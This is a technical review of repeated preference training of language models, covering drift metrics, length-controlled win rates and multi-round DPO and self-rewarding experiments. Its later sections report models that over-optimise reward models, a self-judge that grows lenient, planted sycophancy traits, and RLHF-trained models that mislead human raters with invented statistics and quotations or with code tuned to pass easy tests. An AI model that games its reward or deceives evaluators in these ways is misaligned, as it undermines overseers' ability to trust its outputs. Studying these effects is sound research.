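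### Novelty and variety

The simplest measure of novelty is an answer's average surprise under a fixed language model, which we can call the reader model:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_{\text{reader}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a reader model assigns to the text. The reader model must stay the same in every round and should preferably come from a different model family than the policy, so that it doesn't share the policy's tendencies.

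Repetition can make strange text look ordinary. Suppose that a bizarre 50-token passage has an average surprise of 3 nats per token the first time and 0.1 nats in each of nine repeats. The average over the whole answer is 0.39 nats, a perplexity of only 1.5. Roe and colleagues therefore also calculated perplexity on short blocks, without showing the reader model anything that came before. For a block of L tokens, w₁ to w_L, the formula is

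$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{block}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_{\text{reader}}(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

With 50-token blocks, the perplexity stays near 20 because the reader model scores each block without the earlier copies. This works only if the block is no longer than the repeated passage. A 200-token block would contain four copies and have a perplexity of about 2.3. Cutting text into blocks also raises the perplexity of normal writing, since a block may begin in the middle of a sentence, so the scores should be compared with those of same-length blocks from the original model. Neither version of perplexity can distinguish an original phrase from a mistake.

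Variety requires a different measure, because it depends on what else the policy could have written. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

H is the entropy of the policy's answers to prompt x, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so an average of 0.69 nats gives a branching factor of 2. To estimate this average, 50 answers are sampled for each prompt, and the entropy per token is averaged within each answer and then across all 50. For long answers, the negative log-probability of the sampled tokens is used instead of the entropy to save computation, since it approaches the entropy as the answer gets longer.

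Length can distort the result because the branching factor usually falls as an answer continues. Suppose it is 4 over the first 100 tokens and 2 after that. A model that writes 100 tokens scores 4, while one that writes 400 scores about 2.4, even though both have the same branching factor at every position they share. Researchers can avoid this by comparing models at the same positions, as Yang and colleagues did by calculating the branching factor for every five tokens.

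A stock opening can lower the branching factor without any training. When Yang and colleagues gave base models a short prefix in the style of a trained assistant, the branching factor dropped quickly. The measure also counts different wordings as different choices, so a model that expresses one idea in many ways can have a high branching factor.

To measure overlap in meaning, researchers often turn each answer into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and average the cosine similarity of every pair:

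$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A single similarity figure mixes content with wording. *GENIE* (2026) tested several measures by changing one thing in a story, such as the narrator or setting, and separately by paraphrasing the story. A measure of content should change with the edits but not with the paraphrases. The average cosine distance from other stories rose by 0.05 both when the narrator changed and when only the style did, and it barely moved when the plot changed. A measure based on file compression changed more with paraphrasing than with the edits.

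The alternative proposed in *GENIE* compares stories one feature at a time. Language models first list the features that matter for the task, such as plot, setting and narrative perspective. They then write questions for each story prompt without reference to that list, and only afterwards assign each question to a feature. Another model answers the questions for the new story and for every story in a fixed comparison group, then rates how similar the answers are. The novelty of story d on feature f is the average dissimilarity:

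$$G(d,f) = \frac{1}{|Q_f|}\sum_{q\in Q_f}\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big(1-\mathrm{sim}(a_{q,d},\,a_{q,p})\big)$$

Q_f is the set of questions about the feature, P is the comparison group, and a is the answer to a question. Features are scored separately, so the measure could show that the settings in a model's stories are becoming stranger while the plots stay the same. Each score rose when its feature changed and hardly moved after paraphrasing.

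The meaning of a high novelty score depends on the comparison group. In *GENIE*, this group was 3,404 stories by 21 models, so a high score means that a story differs from other models' stories, though people may have written many like it. The stories being scored should also be similar in length to those in the comparison group. One prompting method seemed to increase novelty the most, but its stories averaged 98 words, while those in the comparison group averaged 488. The scoring procedure also discards incoherent stories, because they can score as highly novel. A study of drift should report how many stories it discards in each round, since an increase may itself be drift. The procedure has so far been tested only on fiction.

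### Distance and reward

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved overall, and researchers can estimate it from a sample of the policy's answers. They should measure it from the original model, because small moves in each round can add up to a large one. The total also depends on answer length. At 0.05 nats per token, it is 10 nats for a 200-token answer and 20 nats for a 400-token answer.

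KL divergence doesn't distinguish improvement from drift, and it can be very small even when a habit has become much more common. If the share of answers containing a particular metaphor rises from 5% to 15% and nothing else changes, the divergence is only 0.07 nats.

Tracking reward can show whether the policy is exploiting errors in its reward model. In simulations like those of Gao and colleagues, the sign is a widening gap between the trained reward model's scores and those of the larger "gold" model that supplied the preferences. But if the gold model also overrates lists, the gap can stay small while the answers use more and more of them.

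When people are the raters, fresh preferences can replace the gold model. Nie and colleagues, for example, tested old reward models on newer batches of annotations. Low agreement between the two is hard to interpret, because the policy's answers may have changed, the pairs may have become harder to separate, or the annotators' tastes may have shifted.

Average scores can hide disagreement about the best answers, which have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distributions of scores using maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. They first rescaled both models' scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, because reward models have no common unit. With r for the trained model's scores, s for the gold model's, and a prime for a second independent draw, the measure is

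$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,s)]$$

The function k is close to 1 for similar scores and close to 0 for distant ones. When both sets of scores have the same distribution, the three terms cancel and MMD is zero. A large MMD means scores from the same model resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's scores.

MMD compares the overall distributions of the two models' scores, so it can miss disagreements about particular answers. If one model gives three answers scores of −1, 0 and 1, and the other gives them 1, 0 and −1, MMD is zero even though the rankings are opposite. A correlation between the scores would reveal the disagreement. Rescaling the scores separately in every round can also hide drift, because it removes any uniform rise in the trained model's scores. Researchers can prevent this by using the first round's mean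 and variance throughout.

*SAHOO* compares distributions of answers instead of scores. It calculates the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the original answers' embeddings would have to move to match the new ones. This detects a general shift but doesn't identify what changed.

### Accuracy

Questions with known answers are the most direct test of accuracy, although small changes are hard to detect. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a two-point drop could be due to chance. Changes in style can also affect the score. If a program looks for the answer in a particular format, it may mark correct answers wrong when a policy starts writing longer conclusions.

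Longer answers need a claim-level check, in which a person or model divides an answer into separate factual claims and compares each with a reliable source. The share of correct claims can be misleading on its own. An answer with 9 correct claims out of 10 and one with 27 out of 30 are both 90% accurate, but the longer one contains three errors instead of one. A policy can also raise its share by making very few claims. Reporting the number of correct and incorrect claims in each answer avoids both problems.

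A third measure is how often raters choose the wrong answer when only one of two is correct. If this error rate rises over the rounds, the policy's mistakes may be getting more persuasive. The rate could also rise because a better policy answers the easy questions correctly, so its remaining mistakes come from harder ones, on which raters would do worse anyway. Comparing rounds on questions of similar difficulty removes much of this effect.

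When nobody knows the correct answer, researchers can compare a rater model with people, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. They need to count disagreements on individual pairs as well as compare overall preferences. For example, if one response in each pair is a list, people might choose the list in half of the pairs and the model might choose it in the other half. Both would choose lists equally often but disagree on every pair. Even perfect agreement with people doesn't show that the model is accurate, because both may miss the same mistakes.

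### Length-controlled win rates

Many studies report a policy's win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer to that of a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

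The result depends heavily on length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model to be either concise or detailed, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. It begins with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice:

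$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{s.d.}}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The θ terms represent the general strength of the tested model m and the baseline b. The middle term is the effect of length, and tanh makes each further increase in length count for less. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of instruction x, written γ_x.

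Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from the results of all models together. They then fit the remaining terms separately for each model. Finally, they set the length term to zero, predict the probability of a win on each instruction and average the predictions.

Suppose a model's strength term is 0.2 below the baseline's, φ is 0.9, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. Ignoring instruction difficulty, its raw win rate is σ(−0.2 + 0.69), or 62%. Without the length term, the win rate is σ(−0.2), or 45%.

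After this correction, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline model scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was borderline significant (p = 0.07).

A developer can still game the corrected score. When Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters, the regression attributed the losses to length, and the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects reduced the score to 12.2%. The correction also removes any advantage longer answers had because the extra length made them better.

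The regression does not control for lists, emojis, bold type, tone or the judge's preference for its own style. Dubois and colleagues note that researchers can add terms for such features, but they have to identify the features first. Changing the judge did not change the ranking in a small check with three judges and five models. A study of drift should report the corrected win rate alongside the raw win rate and the average length. Otherwise, a policy could double the length of its answers every round without this showing in the results.

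### Testing for amplification

A test for amplification compares how strongly the preferences favour a feature with how much the feature grows in the policy's answers. Suppose that a metaphor appears in 10% of preferred answers and 8% of rejected ones. After training, its share of the policy's answers has gone from 5% to 15%. Odds ratios put both changes on the same scale:

$$\frac{0.10/0.90}{0.08/0.92} = 1.28 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.15/0.85}{0.05/0.95} = 3.35$$

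The odds that the policy's answers contain the metaphor have more than tripled, but those odds are only 28% higher in preferred answers than in rejected ones. On a log scale, the change in the policy is about five times as large as the difference between preferred and rejected answers.

If the metaphor itself causes the preference, an odds ratio of 1.28 corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.25 points. The formula for the optimal policy then predicts that one round of training with a β of 0.2 will multiply the odds of a metaphor by about 3.4. The test can therefore show that a small preference has become a large change, but it can't distinguish over-optimisation from training that worked as designed.

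A metaphor can be more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones even if raters don't like it, because it may simply be more common in longer or better answers. A stronger test would remove this difference from the data, for example by discarding pairs until the metaphor is equally common in preferred and rejected answers, and train again. If the metaphor still spreads, something else is responsible. Training on the same pairs with randomly assigned winners would show how much the metaphor's frequency changes without any preference.

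The preference is also easy to misjudge because it is so small. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.28 runs from about 0.9 to 1.7, which includes 1, or no preference. With 10,000 pairs, it narrows to about 1.2 to 1.4. For the policy, 1,000 answers before and after training give an interval of about 2.4 to 4.7.

*DCRM* (2025) makes a similar comparison for broader qualities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. It records how preferred answers differ from rejected ones, and how a model's answers after training differ from those before. The two sets of differences had similar distributions, which suggests that models learn the contrasts in their training pairs. Models could still be exaggerating those contrasts, because the distributions show how common each kind of difference is, not how large.

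Researchers can measure drift without choosing every feature in advance. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) compares how often features inside a language model, which become active for particular kinds of text, are active in chosen and rejected answers. One version records only whether a feature's activity passes a threshold, so it would treat an answer that mentions one goblin much like an answer that mentions ten. Another keeps the difference in frequency. For qualities that are hard to count, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses a language model to choose from a list the preference that an answer seems to serve, such as the level of background knowledge it assumes. Researchers can label both the training pairs and the policy's new answers this way, but the labels are guesses about a rater's reasons.

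Repeating the comparison in every round also shows whether raters still prefer the metaphor, which helps separate their tastes from errors in the reward model.

### The minimum evidence for the full hypothesis

To test whether repeated training favours novelty over accuracy, researchers need to measure style, novelty and accuracy on the same saved models over at least three rounds. Three rounds plus the original model give four scores for each measure. Four unrelated scores would rise at every step by chance one time in 24, so the trend should also appear in more than one independent run.

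The hypothesis holds only if novelty or a stylistic feature keeps growing while accuracy falls, or while accuracy stalls and ratings rise. Any increase in novelty should also appear on short blocks and when outputs of equal length are compared. The ratings must come from a rater whose preferences were not used in training, and ideally from people as well as a judge model.

The experiment needs a comparison with a single, longer round that uses the same total number of preferences and moves the policy equally far from the original model. If the policy from the single round changes in the same way, the cause is the amount of preference training, not its repetition.

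## What do experiments over several rounds find?

Answer length has the longest record of any stylistic feature in repeated preference training, because AlpacaEval reports it next to every win rate. In two sets of experiments from 2024, answers grew much longer when researchers did nothing to limit length.

### A model that grades its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B as both policy and judge. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each preference round, the model wrote four answers to every prompt and graded each one out of five. The highest- and lowest-graded answers became a pair for DPO. The next round started from the newly trained model, which also did the grading.

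In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 characters before any preference training to 1,552 after one round and 2,552 after two. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The researchers acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain, but they didn't correct for it. In a blind test on 50 instructions, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models by wider margins, so some of the improvement was probably real.

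Output length grew by 42% in the first preference round and by 64% in the second. If this bias came only from extrapolating beyond the original comparisons, it should have weakened by the second round. But that round also used 6,942 preference pairs instead of 3,964, and the judge had changed, so these two figures can't establish the cause.

The grading instructions award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but have no separate point for correctness. Accuracy fell a little in both preference rounds on four of the five standard tests in the paper's main results. Scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, went from 57.5% to 54.5% and then 53.1%, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 69%. Yuan and colleagues think the training prompts had little to do with the skills these tests need. Two preference rounds in a single run are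 too few to establish a trend, but the hypothesis predicts this combination of rising ratings, growing length and slightly falling accuracy.

### A rule against length, and a judge that became lenient

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a four-round version of the same loop on Llama 3 8B, with a rule meant to stop answers from getting longer. The policy writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each one eleven times. If the average grades run from 3 to 5, for example, then at one setting the rule treats all answers graded 4.2 or higher as equally good and picks the shortest as the winner. It picks the longest answer graded 3.8 or lower as the loser.

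| Preference rounds | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.1% | 25.5% | 1,943 |
| 1 | 27.6% | 27.9% | 1,949 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 32.7% | 2,001 |
| 3 | 37.2% | 35.5% | 2,064 |
| 4 | 39.5% | 39.4% | 2,003 |

After four rounds under the rule of choosing short winners, the answers were only 3% longer. Although the same model wrote and judged the answers, three rounds under the rule kept its answers short without removing its bias toward length as a judge. When the researchers dropped the rule for the fourth round alone, the average length rose from 2,064 characters to 2,212.

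The judge also became more lenient, which the researchers did not want. To improve its grading, they had the model compare pairs of its own written judgments and trained it to prefer the winners. The model chose the judgment that gave the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. As a result, the judge's average grade for the original model's answers rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7 after two rounds of this training.

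DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so a judge that inflates every grade equally does no harm. But grades near the maximum leave little room to separate a good answer from a very good one, and the researchers report that this made further improvements hard to detect. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds, partly because it had also begun to favour whichever judgment came first.

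*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a theoretical account of self-rewarding, but it doesn't explain the lengthening. In that account, the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current policy. This is the case where raters like text typical of the current model, with α equal to 1, so each round sharpens the distribution around answers that were already likely. But each additional token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so this reward would tend to favour short answers. The answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiment grew longer, which suggests that grading against written instructions adds a preference for longer answers that the theory doesn't include.

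Self-training can also stop working. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports a three-round test in which a judge model chose the preference pairs. For a version of Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate was 20.3% after the first round, 21.8% after the second and 16.9% after the third. The paper's own method, which uses the reward implied by a DPO model, also did worse in the third round. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round caused the decline.

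### What a length penalty changes

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, put the penalty into the loss instead of the choice of pairs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, starting each from the last policy. Starling-RM-34B, a reward model that stayed the same throughout, chose the winners in the second and third rounds. The first round used existing answers that GPT-4 had ranked. The loss for each pair is

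$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

Here m is the difference in log-ratios from the ordinary DPO loss, |y| is an answer's length in tokens, and α is 0.02. If the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, the second term is 2. The pair then starts training with a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.88. The policy therefore starts by learning about seven times as much from a winner that is 100 tokens shorter as from one that is 100 tokens longer.

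Liu and colleagues applied no penalty in the first round, because the answers were then about as long as those of leading models.

| Policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 17.7% | 1,376 |
| After round 1 | 30.5% | 29.4% | 2,058 |
| After round 2, with penalty | 41.7% | 42.1% | 1,938 |
| After round 3, with penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 2,045 |
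| After round 3, without penalty | 57.6% | 45.5% | about 5,600 |

Without the penalty, the average answer was about four times as long as the starting model's. The raw win rate was seven points higher than with the penalty, but the length-controlled rate was five points lower. (One sentence in the paper gives the corrected rate as 12%. The results table has 45.5%, which is 12 points below the raw rate, so the 12% is probably a slip.)

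The unpenalised policy did worse than a policy trained for a single round on Arena-Hard, another test with a model judge, which consists of difficult user requests. It won 18.1% of comparisons, while the single-round policy won 22.1%. On AlpacaEval, the extra rounds had brought a large gain, with raw win rates of 57.6% for the unpenalised policy and 30.4% for the single-round one. One of the long answers that the paper prints as examples, about why people can see the moon by day, includes the false claim that a full moon is "almost as luminous as the sun".

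The choice of reward model may have made the lengthening worse. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that using Starling-RM-34B to choose the winners for one round gave worse results than using the policy's own grading, and mentions length bias as a possible reason. Liu and colleagues collected new answers in the second and third rounds but never retrained the reward model on them, so nothing could correct such a bias.

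Repeating rounds had an effect of its own in this study. New rounds raised the win rate, whereas extra passes over the first batch of pairs brought no significant gain. A test of drift needs to compare repeated rounds with one longer round. This result provides part of that comparison, although the single batch contained fewer pairs than the three rounds together.

The length penalty didn't prevent every loss of accuracy. With it, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 73.7% after the first round to 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third. The TruthfulQA score rose from 55.1% to 57.9%, then fell to 57.6%. Liu and colleagues don't give these scores for the policy trained without the penalty, so the effect of lengthening on accuracy remains unknown.

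### Planted traits

A longer answer may simply contain more useful information. To avoid this ambiguity, Roe and colleagues planted seven traits that no user needs and tracked how they changed: mystical bliss, superstitious luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and a "misalignment" expressed as reckless advice, such as putting a whole bonus into one start-up. They scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait and applied their 15-point threshold for amplification.

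Two of Roe and colleagues' three training methods involved no preferences. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, a fresh copy of the original model learned to imitate its predecessor's answers in each cycle. A trait sometimes grew when the datasets were tiny, but the result was fragile. The lucky trait grew with 24 planted examples and died out with 26. When each cycle used 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss trait stayed at about the same level. Across several traits, the trait grew in 43 of 170 reruns that began from the same planted model, but in only one of 170 when the researchers planted it again from scratch.

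The second method replaced answers with free-form documents, to imitate how machine-written text gets into later models' training data. It amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials. These results fit the idea that copying weakens a trait slightly each time and rarely strengthens it. One exception, cited by Roe and colleagues, is a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-2's political bias grew as the model trained repeatedly on its own articles.

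DPO gave a different result. Roe and colleagues first trained a trait into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 100 preference pairs. In each later cycle, they took 40 to 160 prompts and labeled the newest model's answer as preferred and the original model's answer as rejected. They then continued training from the newest model.

The lucky trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle, across penalties from 0.025 to 0.4. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly changed. In the early cycles, the trait scores were very close to the original model's, so a contrast too weak to show clearly in the scores was enough to start the growth. Roe and colleagues also used the model from two cycles earlier as the loser instead of the original. The lucky trait still grew reliably, so the growth doesn't require comparison with a much earlier model.

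The answers stayed readable but became stylistically extreme, with much shorter sentences on average by the fourth cycle. One bliss model produced "You're not broken. You're not failing. You're simply... human. And that is enough." These sentences are ordinary and together offer a familiar kind of consolation, so they are a poor example of novelty if novelty means improbable text.

The branching factor rose at first, along with the lucky trait. In three runs with the weakest penalties and larger datasets, it fell sharply after the second or third cycle, and coherence dropped too. A rise in the branching factor doesn't mean that an outside model would assign the answers lower probability. The experiment therefore shows growing variety, followed in some runs by collapse, rather than steady drift toward novelty.

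In this experiment, Roe and colleagues stipulated that the newest model would always win, as a stand-in for users who have come to like whatever the current model does. The result shows what repeated DPO does with a consistent preference for recent outputs, but not whether real raters have such a preference. Real raters might also stop choosing the newer answer when it becomes absurd, which this design didn't allow.

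### Why resets worked

When each DPO cycle started again from the original model, the lucky and misanthropy traits mostly didn't grow. The lucky trait did grow in one run, which used a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, but it stopped rising after the second cycle. Roe and colleagues conclude that limiting how many cycles build on one another may be an effective defence.

Continued training alone wasn't enough, however. When they fine-tuned one model on its own documents without ever resetting it, no trait grew. In reruns of the imitation experiment on hopelessness, hopelessness grew in 20 of 30 runs with resets and 16 of 30 without. Resets made a difference only in DPO, where each pair pushes the model toward one kind of answer and away from another.

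The mathematics of DPO suggests that the protection may also depend on how long each cycle's training lasts. When winners come from the previous policy π_{k−1} and losers from the original π₀, the reward that best explains the pairs is log(π_{k−1}/π₀). The optimal policies are then

$$\text{continued:}\quad \pi_k \propto \pi_{k-1}\left(\frac{\pi_{k-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{reset:}\quad \pi_k \propto \pi_0\left(\frac{\pi_{k-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

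Suppose β is 0.1 and the previous policy differs from the original only in having 10% higher odds of showing the trait. At the optimum, one more cycle would raise those odds to 2.9 times the original odds with continued training and 2.6 times with a reset. A reset would barely help, because the reward grows as the policy moves away from the original.

The runs probably stopped far short of this optimum. In the main experiment, each cycle used at most 160 pairs, two per update, so the model received no more than 80 small updates. Continued training accumulates these updates across cycles, while a reset discards them before the next cycle. The trait grew after a reset only in a run with heavier training, which fits this explanation, although the formula doesn't explain why the growth then stopped. A developer who trains for much longer in each round, and whose raters favour whatever is newest,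 shouldn't rely on resets as much.

### Correcting a reward model over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested resets with much longer training and a rater whose preferences never changed. The rater was a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which chose the winners in every round in place of people. Reward models with 70 million parameters learned from these choices, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained against them. The experiment tested how far errors in their scores would skew the policy's training.

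In the first round, once the policy's KL divergence from the original model passed about 200 nats, its average gold score fell below zero, while its scores from the small reward model remained high. With resets and new comparisons, later policies kept positive gold scores even at high divergences. The gap between the two reward models' scores narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement had come by the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

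Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200 nats. Pooling also gave the reward model more data, covering up to 4,000 instructions by the fourth round, while the alternatives used 1,000. Wolf and colleagues had no single-round run with 4,000 comparisons on the original model's answers, which would have separated the benefit of more data from that of newer data. Newer data also helped on its own, since a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round model.

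Combining old and new reward models helped less than pooling the data. Averaging the models' scores or weights gave about the same result as using the newest model alone. When Wolf and colleagues increased the reward models to 160 million parameters, averaging the scores worked almost as well as pooling the data.

Policies that started each round from the last one did far worse. They over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, because after so much optimisation the policy had concentrated its probability on few continuations and had little left to explore. The compromise, which moved the starting point only part of the way to the last policy, improved steadily on average, but the runs that had gone most wrong did not recover.

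These results show that repeated comparisons can correct a reward model, but they don't show what happened to the writing. Wolf and colleagues measured gold scores, KL divergence and the mismatch between reward models, not length, other stylistic features or novelty. They also limited answers to 256 tokens, which ruled out runaway length.

### Why some experiments find drift and others find correction

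| Study | What decides the winner | Start of each round | Comparisons | Preference rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The policy's own grades | Last policy | Newest | 2 | Answers 134% longer |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | The policy's own grades and a rule against length | Last policy | Newest | 4 | Answers 3% longer; judge more lenient |
| Liu and colleagues, no penalty | Fixed reward model after round 1 | Last policy | Newest | 3 | Answers about four times as long |
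| Liu and colleagues, with penalty | Fixed reward model after round 1 | Last policy | Newest | 3 | Answers 49% longer, all from the unpenalised first round |
| Roe and colleagues, continued DPO | Newest answer always wins | Last policy | Newest | At least 4 | Three of four traits grew |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO with resets | Newest answer always wins | Original model | Newest | At least 4 | Little or no growth |
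| Wolf and colleagues, best version | Gold reward model | Original model | All rounds pooled | 4 | Over-optimisation shrank |
| Wolf and colleagues, continued | Gold reward model | Last policy | Sample from all rounds | 4 | Policy failed to recover |

The experiments differ mainly in whether any part of the loop can penalize an excess. Wolf and colleagues had the gold model compare the latest answers in every round. If a small reward model had overrated some quirk, the gold model could rank it lower, and the next reward model would learn from the correction. Liu and colleagues generated new answers but kept the same reward model, so its mistakes carried over from round to round. Yuan and colleagues used a new judge in every round but added no outside judgments after the first stage. Roe and colleagues used a design in which an older answer could never win a comparison.

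The studies also measure success differently. The gold score in Wolf and colleagues' experiment would have hidden any excess that the gold model scored highly. Yuan and colleagues' policy would look successful by a similar standard, since its own judge gave the longer answers high scores. Style can therefore drift in the same run that corrects a reward model.

Continued training did worse than resets in both experiments that compared them, but for different reasons. In one, small shifts in the same direction added up, and in the other, a policy that had already gone wrong lost the variety it needed to recover. Continued training doesn't always fail, since Liu and colleagues' penalised policy improved through three continued rounds and its outputs didn't get longer after the first. A direct penalty was enough there, but it targeted a feature the researchers had identified beforehand, so it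 would have missed an unexpected habit such as a favourite metaphor.

### Small models and simulated raters

The policies trained on preferences had between 410 million and 70 billion parameters, and the only preference experiments with resets used the two smallest (410 million and 4 billion). Size could affect the results in either direction. Earlier work on DPO found that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length, so these experiments may overstate how fast a large model's answers would lengthen. But larger policies may be better at finding a judge's weaknesses. Gao and colleagues, however, found that over-optimisation followed a similar curve for policies of different sizes, which is one reason Wolf and colleagues give for using such a small policy.

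The use of simulated raters is probably the more serious limitation. No person chose between answers in any of these loops once the rounds had begun. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, reward models favoured the longer answers and people didn't, so human raters might have stopped the lengthening much earlier. A fixed reward model's scoring also doesn't change with repeated exposure to a phrase, whereas people may tire of the phrase or come to regard it as normal. The judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* became more lenient within two rounds because its own training rewarded high grades, not because of repeated exposure to answers.

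Simulated raters are still realistic for developers who train mainly on other models' judgments. The loops at Anthropic and Meta are more like training on human judgments, but those teams changed their data and instructions as they went, so nobody can tell what would have happened without those changes.

A more informative experiment would repeat Wolf and colleagues' procedure with a higher limit on length, and record stylistic features and surprise under a fixed outside model in each round. This would show whether a policy can drift in style while its reward model is getting better. The experiment needn't take much computing time, since one four-round run of the original procedure took about 35 hours on a single Nvidia A100 processor, and scoring the answers took about 18 more.

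## Does accuracy fall while ratings rise?

As ratings rise, accuracy may fall, stay flat, or rise by less. Among the multi-round experiments, Liu and colleagues' length-penalised policy came closest to the first outcome. Its win rate with a judge model rose while its accuracy fell on school mathematics, though not on TruthfulQA. Single-round studies have measured correctness more carefully, some with human raters.

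### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithm problems.

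People then judged whether the outputs were correct, without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
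|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases while ratings rose, which is the second outcome. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the trained model didn't look more convincing just because its remaining mistakes were on harder questions. The students also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

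The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take most people around 15 minutes to read. Readers had three minutes, so they had to rely on the evidence in the argument. After training, the model invented more convincing statistics and quotations. Some of the change was better writing. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, so readers could tell that something was wrong. Training made the arguments more consistent and removed that clue.

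The programming reward was cruder. Wen and colleagues found that the students wrote only a few simple tests per program, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. After training, the policy's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% and had an error that was easy to find. Training does little to make a policy handle difficult cases if the reward ignores them, so the reading results are better evidence about ordinary preference training.

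A control experiment suggests that the reward is the cause. When the researchers rewarded only correct outputs, correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. In the reading task, this reward did not improve the arguments, and evaluators often remained unsure about correct answers.

Both models are small and old by current standards. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

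### More facts and more mistakes

Checking an answer about history or science claim by claim gives a more detailed picture than a single verdict. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) counted correct and incorrect claims before and after one round of DPO on Llama 2 70B. They followed the recipe of Yuan and colleagues, in which the policy grades its own answers. A judge model preferred the trained policy to its predecessor in 72.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons.

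| Questions | Change in length | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | +22% | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7% → 42.3% |
| Factual questions from AlpacaEval | +64% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6% → 41.6% |
| Other knowledge questions | +69% | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4% → 52.9% |

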